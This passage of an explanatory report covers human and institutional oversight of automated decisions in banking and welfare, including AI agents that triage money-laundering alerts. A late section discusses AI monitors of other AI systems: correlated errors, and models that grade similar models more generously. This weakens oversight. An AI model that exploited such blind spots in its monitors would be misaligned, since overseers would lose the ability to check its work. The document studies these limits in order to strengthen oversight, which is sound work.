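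Planted cases may also improve detection, but this is less certain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding 50 planted cases to 150 ordinary ones raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms. The students had a third more cases to search and took about 5% longer to decide that a screen contained no target. In another experiment, students searched for two letters, and planting only one did not help them find the other. A bank that planted only structuring cases might not get better at noticing false invoices.

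Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found a less encouraging result with images that were harder to tell apart. They compared planted cases with the system used in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Students had to find blurred discs, which stood for tumours, and ignore sharp-edged ones. To keep the workload equal, only one student read each image in the version with planted cases. With planted cases, the students found more of the targets, but their false alarms almost tripled, because they had become more willing to report a tumour but no better at recognising one.

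Money laundering alerts probably resemble the discs more than the letters, since launderers try to look like ordinary customers. US banks already tend to report when in doubt, so a method that makes analysts more suspicious could lead them to file many needless reports. However, Becker and colleagues mention research that found higher detection rates at airports with Threat Image Projection than at those without it. Those airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data on the system are classified.

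### Feedback and training on failures

People and AI tended to do better together in experiments where participants learned the right answers, but prompt feedback can backfire when violations are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, and this shift was larger if they received feedback after every case. This is probably because the usual message is "correct, there was nothing there", which teaches people not to expect a target.

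Occasional summaries of performance did not have this effect, but the evidence comes from a single publication. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people checking identity documents, also found no support for feedback as a way to help them catch rare fakes. It adds that feedback on each document would be impossible in real security work, because nobody would need a human screener if they already knew which documents were fake.

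Analysts who are told after each alert that they were right to close it might become quicker to close the next one. A bank could avoid this by giving immediate feedback only on planted cases, in which software errors are common, and a monthly summary of whatever it learns about real ones. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on planted cases, especially missed ones, because people can't learn from a miss they never find out about.

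Training on known failures means showing reviewers examples of the software's past mistakes before they start work. EDPS recommends it, and also recommends teaching reviewers how to respond to the most common failures and which kind of error does more harm. It says research has shown that exposure to failures can reduce automation bias, but gives no figures. General warnings are probably not enough, since wrong recommendations still misled doctors who had spent 20 hours learning to use AI critically. The examples also go out of date, because a new version of the software may fail in different ways.

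### Time, targets and blame

These measures won't help much if reviewers lack the time to use them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were small and examined how participants experienced the work, without measuring how many errors they caught.

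Pressure from managers can also undermine human review, even when the review screen is well designed. According to EDPS, many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without properly reviewing them, partly because managers set performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. In Poland, some local managers discouraged or even banned changes to the profiles generated by the job-centre software because they feared scrutiny from above.

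A bank could instead judge analysts partly on how often they catch planted errors and how often they wrongly override the software in planted cases. It could also reduce the number of alerts when it adds steps to the review. It also has to protect people who override the software. EDPS says staff must be able to do so without fearing consequences from their employer, and that after a failure an organisation should investigate its procedures and the number of alerts as well as why one person missed something. A bank could follow this advice by never holding a reasoned override against an analyst simply because it later proves wrong. EDPS supports its advice with examples rather than trials of such protections.

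Asking analysts for a written reason makes them think and leaves a record that others can check. But if the bank requires a reason only for overriding the software, agreeing becomes the easier choice. The bank can fix this by asking for a short reason in every case, before the analyst sees the software's answer. That note then serves as the record whether or not the analyst and the software agree.

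Planted cases can undermine protection too. If managers punish analysts for each miss, the analysts may start looking for signs that a case is a test instead of signs of laundering. The airports' rule is a better model here because it depends on a screener's overall rate and leads to more training.

### One analyst's alerts

Suppose an AI agent researches each of a bank's alerts and recommends either closing it or investigating further. An analyst reviews 80 alerts a day, at five minutes each. Combining the measures above, the work might go as follows:

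1. The agent saves its recommendation where the analyst can't see it. The screen shows the customer's business, the transactions and any explanation the customer has given.
2. The analyst chooses "close", "investigate" or "can't tell yet" and writes a sentence naming the fact that mattered most. "Can't tell yet" leads to a request for more information.
3. The screen reveals the agent's recommendation, with each claim linked to the record behind it. If the agent and analyst agree, the decision stands.
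4. If they disagree, a senior analyst receives the file without either answer. The bank mixes in some files on which they agreed, so that the senior analyst can't assume every file is disputed.
5. Four planted alerts arrive each day, two with wrong recommendations and two with correct ones. The analyst learns the result of each immediately, and the bank removes them before they can end up in a report to FinCEN.

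In the restaurant owner's case, the analyst would read about the ten cash deposits and the kitchen equipment sale before learning that the agent had recommended an investigation. The note might read "Sale of equipment explains the cash; invoice matches." The senior analyst would then check the same invoice without knowing who had found it convincing.

The four planted alerts take 20 of the day's 400 minutes. If a fifth of the real alerts need a five-minute second review, the remaining 380 minutes are enough for about 63 real alerts instead of 80. If the manager kept the target at 80, each review would have to take just under four minutes, and analysts would probably start writing the same sentence every time.

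The analyst can still use the facts the agent gathered when its recommendation is hidden. However, the agent also chooses which facts to gather, and if it leaves out a second account, the analyst can't ask about it. For a few files each week, the analyst should collect the records without the agent's help, which would also help the analyst stay practiced at it.

The bank could show the recommendation from the start on a randomly chosen fifth of alerts. If analysts agree with the agent on 95% of those alerts but only 80% of the rest, the recommendation is clearly influencing them. The planted cases would show whether that influence improves or worsens their decisions. With two wrong recommendations a day, the bank would have about 40 per analyst after a month, enough for a rough estimate of the catch rate. It could also compare analysts using the new procedure with those using the old one.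 If the new procedure catches no more errors and prevents no needless overrides, the bank should drop it and give analysts more time for each alert.

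## Human judgment over the system as a whole

An analyst who reviews alerts can decide whether one customer's cash looks suspicious, but usually has no say in whether the filter should add up fifteen days of deposits, or whether the bank should use it at all. Other people make those choices, often before any case comes up. One good decision at that stage can prevent errors that reviewers would otherwise have to catch one at a time. If Australia's ministers had refused to let the department average people's annual income, Robodebt's false debts would never have reached a caseworker.

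### Green's objection to human oversight laws

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents about how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

He argues that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack. A ban on solely automated decisions changes little in courts or child protection, where a person already makes the final decision. Discretion helps only if officials override the algorithm in the right cases, and judges often don't. Meaningful involvement is supposed to require authority to disagree, an understanding of the algorithm and attention to other evidence. Judges already have the authority, but explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and training reduces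 automation bias without eliminating it.

His second objection is that these policies make poor tools look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing if they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it improves sentencing, which it can't do without changing some sentences.

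Human oversight can also shift blame downwards. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to deploy such a tool.

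A tool with Detroit's 96% error rate can still be useful if a person checks its output before anyone acts on it. About the same share of money laundering alerts at large US banks lead to no report, but an analyst checks each one before the bank acts. The danger in Detroit was that the tool's output led straight to an arrest. Green would ban police facial recognition even if it were accurate, because he thinks it violates civil liberties, and human review would not resolve that objection.

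His account of the evidence is a little out of date. He mentions the Allegheny hotline workers as an exception, and his article came out three years before the Colorado child-protection trial, which found that teams with a risk score protected children better. But that trial is the kind of evidence he wanted agencies to produce before relying on human oversight. Bail judges with a similar tool mostly did worse than the algorithm, so an agency can't assume its own staff will do well.

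### Justification, evidence and approval

Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, an agency would write a report to justify using an algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited however well the algorithm worked. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

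| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Algorithm decides most or all cases | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | People alone |

An algorithm should count as trustworthy only if tests show that it is accurate and fair at its specific task, the agency can measure the outcome reasonably well, and outsiders can inspect the code, the training data and how developers built it. The evidence should be stronger when the stakes are higher.

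If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to test the two together. Green suggests first testing members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then the officials who would use the algorithm. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if decisions improve, and should keep monitoring its use, for example by checking whether officials override it more often for one racial group.

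In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and seeks approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the City Council's permission before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses each proposal at a public meeting. US federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a draft, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

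Robodebt would probably have failed the first stage. Staff could have taken a few hundred people whose fortnightly pay they knew, averaged each person's annual income across the year and counted how many false debts resulted. The second stage would have been less certain to stop it. Elected ministers approved the scheme based on a proposal that didn't mention averaging. Publishing the report would have given welfare lawyers a chance to object, but only if it had described the calculation honestly.

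Green's proposal would also require an agency to justify a new algorithm much more thoroughly than its existing practice. At the US disability office whose judges granted claims at such different rates, a long approval process would have left applicants with those judges in the meantime. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm without keeping its existing practice. Still, the public would have a fairer choice if the agency had to publish the error rate of its current decisions next to the algorithm's.

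### Institutionalised distrust

The people who approve and audit a system can fail too. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can remove a government, courts can overturn its decisions and no single office holds all the power, so citizens can rely on officials without having to believe they are all honest. Applying this institutionalised distrust to AI means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives.

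Six principles follow from this: justification, limited terms, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability and transparency. For example, a welfare agency that hires an outside firm to audit its benefits software could publish the audits, along with evidence that the firm's methods find real errors. It could change firms every few years, because an auditor that hopes for repeat work has a reason to go easy on the client. It could require more than one person to sign off on each audit and give the auditor no power to extend its own role. Claimants could challenge a failed audit before a court or another independent body.

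Some of these principles conflict. A new firm is less likely to be too friendly with the agency, but it knows less about the software. Collective decisions can serve different purposes. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, at least two people must generally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. A second person makes it harder for a corrupt or careless official to act alone. But two people who disagree have no majority, so an organisation that wants the accuracy of a majority vote needs at least three.

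The principles address auditors' incentives more than their competence. Rotating auditors and publishing their findings won't help if the auditors don't understand the software. The case for the principles also rests more on democratic theory than on empirical trials, so an agency that adopted them would still need to test whether its auditors found faults.

### Effective challenge

US bank regulators call their version of this idea effective challenge. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, introduced it in April 2011 in guidance called SR 11-7. They had seen banks lose money by trusting faulty models, including value-at-risk. They wanted informed, objective people to look for a model's weaknesses and get it changed, and thought this would depend on those people's incentives, competence and influence.

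The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it jointly. It keeps effective challenge and describes three things that the challengers need:

1. **Expertise.** They know enough to criticise the model on its merits.
2. **Independence.** They are far enough from its developers and users to stay objective.
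3. **Standing.** They have enough influence in the organisation to get it changed.

Earlier failures show why a bank needs all three. At JPMorgan, the office that held the London Whale's positions also developed the model that halved their reported risk, so its developers were not independent. At U.S. Bank, the employees who ran the below-threshold tests had the expertise to see the problem but lacked the standing to lower the thresholds.

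Much of the challenge happens through validation, which has three parts and does not require reviewing individual trades. For a value-at-risk model, a validator first examines whether the model is conceptually sound, for instance by asking why it assumes that returns follow a bell curve. The validator then compares the model's predictions with actual results. If losses exceeded the 99% value-at-risk on twelve days in a year instead of the expected two or three, that would be strong evidence against the model. Finally, the validator keeps monitoring the model as markets and the bank's own business change.

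The agencies also advise banks to consider their models together. If a bank's mortgage, property and capital models all rely on the same forecast of house prices, all three may fail at once even if each has passed its own validation.

It is hard to tell how much effective challenge achieves. SR 11-7 had been in place for nine months when JPMorgan adopted the new value-at-risk model with its spreadsheet error, so a bank can approve a bad model even with the guidance in place. The case doesn't show how many bad models the guidance stopped, and models that banks reject rarely make the news.

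### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

Banks don't have to follow SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to those with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in the trade publication American Banker, describes a shift in emphasis from the 2011 guidance, which was about the risk of using bad models, to the new guidance, which also recognises the risk of not using models.

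The guidance also doesn't cover all the software a bank uses. It excludes generative AI (including language models) and agentic AI because the agencies consider both new and fast-changing. It also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

In the restaurant owner's case, the guidance would cover a machine-learning score for money-laundering risk. It probably would not cover the filter that flags $30,000 of cash in fifteen days, although a bank that had set the threshold by statistical analysis might have to consider whether it does. It would not cover an AI agent that researched the alert. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on managing the risk of models used for anti-money-laundering work. The filter is still subject to some checks, because FFIEC's examination manual calls for independent validation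 of monitoring systems.

Regulators have since paid more attention to the AI they left out. In its April bulletin on the guidance, the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. By June, examiners had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who described growing efforts to contain the risks.

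The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for the agency's own examiners. Its title is a recent executive order's term for what most people call AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and one of its sixteen components covers internal audit and independent challenge.

The OCC (2026) tells examiners that a bank may rank systems by the harm they could do, how much they can do on their own and how closely people oversee them, rather than by how sophisticated they are. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach partly covers rule engines, at least those that act on their own outputs.

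Examiners can also distinguish between a person who approves each output before the bank uses it ("in the loop") and one who monitors the system and can step in ("on the loop"). However, the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. A bank that ignored the suggestion of independent challenge would not break any new rule.

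### Judgmental adjustments and stress scenarios

A bank that discovers a fault in a model may need months to rebuild it. In the meantime, managers can adjust the model's total by hand, which bankers call an overlay. If a model predicts losses of $200 million on $10 billion of loans, and a large employer in the region has just announced it will close, managers might add $40 million. The model doesn't account for the closure, which affects a whole group of borrowers, and an overlay lets managers allow for it without reviewing each loan.

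Stress scenarios use judgment at an earlier point. People describe a possible future, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and models estimate what the bank would lose in it. This lets a bank prepare for events that are missing from its recent data, provided that somebody thinks of them. Banks also combine scenarios to set aside money for expected loan losses, and the weights they choose can matter as much as the model:

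| Scenario | Loss, $ million | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 60% | 30% |
| Adverse | 250 | 30% | 40% |
| Severe | 500 | 10% | 30% |
| **Weighted loss** | | **185** | **280** |

Nobody has touched the model, but the estimate has risen by $95 million.

Banks had to make such choices in the spring of 2020. US unemployment rose to almost 15% in April, which in earlier recessions would have meant many defaults. But Congress was sending people money, and lenders were letting borrowers postpone payments. No model was built on data from a shutdown combined with support on that scale, so managers had to judge how far the old relationship between unemployment and default still held.

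JPMorgan gave significant weight to adverse scenarios and added $15.7 billion to its loan-loss reserves in the first half of 2020. Most of the defaults did not happen, the share of overdue US credit card debt fell, and by the end of 2021 the bank had released nearly all of the added reserves. Those totals combine the models' estimates with managers' adjustments, so they don't show which were less accurate. One good outcome also doesn't prove the caution wrong, since in June 2020 nobody knew whether Congress would extend its support or when a vaccine would arrive.

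Managers can easily abuse the same freedom by setting aside too much in good years and releasing it in bad ones, which makes profits look steadier than they are. In 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission challenged the reserves at SunTrust, a bank in Atlanta, which then cut them by $100 million and restated three years of earnings. Managers who want to look safer or more profitable can also hold too little.

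Because an overlay is a judgment about a total, other people can check it more easily than thousands of separate overrides. A bank could require managers to record the amount, the reason and a date on which the adjustment lapses unless someone independent renews it. It could then compare each overlay with the losses that followed and look for patterns in the direction of the adjustments. If 11 of its last 12 overlays moved profits closer to the target for managers' bonuses, the bank should look for an explanation other than changes in the economy.

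### How these practices compare with Bamberger's remedies

Bamberger wanted more transparency, expert regulators and a continuing collaboration in which human judgment had a recognised role. Effective challenge provides some of this inside the bank. Validators have to understand a model's assumptions and document its limits, and examiners can read that documentation. The public can't, which may be unavoidable because launderers could use it to evade the bank's filters. Green's public reports suit a welfare agency better, because most claimants gain nothing by gaming a formula that calculates their benefits correctly.

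But SR 26-2 does little to address Bamberger's greatest worry, that programmers would change the law while turning it into code, because it leaves out most of the rule engines where that happens. For the models it covers, the agencies emphasise technical knowledge and modelling expertise. A validator with both could confirm that a risk score accurately predicts analysts' past reports without asking whether those analysts understood "reason to suspect" correctly. To catch a misreading of the law, a bank would need a lawyer on the team with enough influence to get the software changed.

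### Whether a second AI could supply the challenge

People with this mix of skills are scarce, but another AI could do much of the reading. It could compare a model's documentation with its code, propose stress scenarios or check every file that an AI agent closed. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the system it checks.

Suppose an agent wrongly closes 50 of 1,000 alerts, and a second AI that gets 10% of cases wrong checks its decisions. If their errors were unrelated, the second AI would miss only about five of the 50. But if half of the agent's errors came from forged invoices that both systems accepted, the second AI would miss those 25 and two or three of the others. It would catch 22 or 23 errors instead of about 45, although its overall accuracy might look the same in a test.

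*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar errors when different companies had built them.

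In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models that graded other models' answers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Both studies tested now-outdated models, but the recent models in *Humanity's First Exam* also made some of the same mistakes as each other.

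The 60% figure doesn't directly apply to a decision such as whether to close an alert, because two systems that are both wrong must give the same answer. For these decisions, a bank needs to know how often the second AI is wrong in the cases that the first gets wrong, which it can measure by giving both the same planted cases. Where it can, it should also give the second AI different information, such as the supplier's own record of a sale instead of the invoice that the customer uploaded. Even models from different companies can't detect a forged invoice if neither has anything to check it against.

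In a letter commenting on a report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the company Certavixx Technologies warns that an AI monitor is a weaker check on a system if the two share models, data or dependencies. It argues that the monitor also needs oversight. The letter includes no measurements, but its argument fits the evidence on shared errors.

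Even a second AI that was unusually good at finding errors would have only the authority people gave it. A bank could let it block a new model until someone answered its objections, but managers could also switch it off, just as U.S. Bank's managers stopped their employees' tests. The second AI is therefore more useful as a source of objections for an independent team than as a replacement for one. It doesn't need to catch every error to be useful in that role, since finding 22 out of 50 at low cost would be a large improvement for a bank that currently finds none.

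### Individual injustice and shared bias

Even good reviewers who assess a system as a whole can approve one that works well on average but treats some people badly. For example, a board might reasonably approve benefits software that is wrong in 1% of 100,000 cases if staff were wrong in 5%. The software would still make 1,000 wrong decisions. If 400 of them affected a group of 1,000 grandparents raising grandchildren, the error rate for that group would be 40%, which can't be seen from the overall rate.

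The board could ask for separate error rates for each group, but only for groups someone had thought to define. Finding that the system is sound also wouldn't restore one grandmother's benefits. She needs a person who can reopen her case, and the legal tests for individual decisions exist for people in her position. Her appeal may also be the board's first sign that the system is failing a whole group, so an agency that gave up individual review would lose some of the information it needs to judge the system.

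Committees have weaknesses of their own. If three people each have a 70% chance of judging a proposal correctly and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will be right about 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it will be right 70% of the time, so the other two members add expense without improving accuracy. Discussion can make matters worse, since people may follow whoever speaks first, and a group that starts out agreeing may end up with a more extreme view.

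A bank's model committee is likely to have these problems. Its members have often learned the same methods and worked through the same calm years, and their bonuses often depend on the same profits. A biased committee can harm more customers than a biased analyst because it can build its mistake into software that handles every file. The committee could reduce this risk by having members record their views privately before they meet, and by including people with different experience, such as a caseworker or a lawyer who represents claimants.

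Government lawyers had already questioned in 2014 whether Robodebt's income averaging was legal. A welfare lawyer on a committee for the scheme would probably have asked the same question, but that would have helped only if the lawyer had the power to delay the launch until someone answered it.
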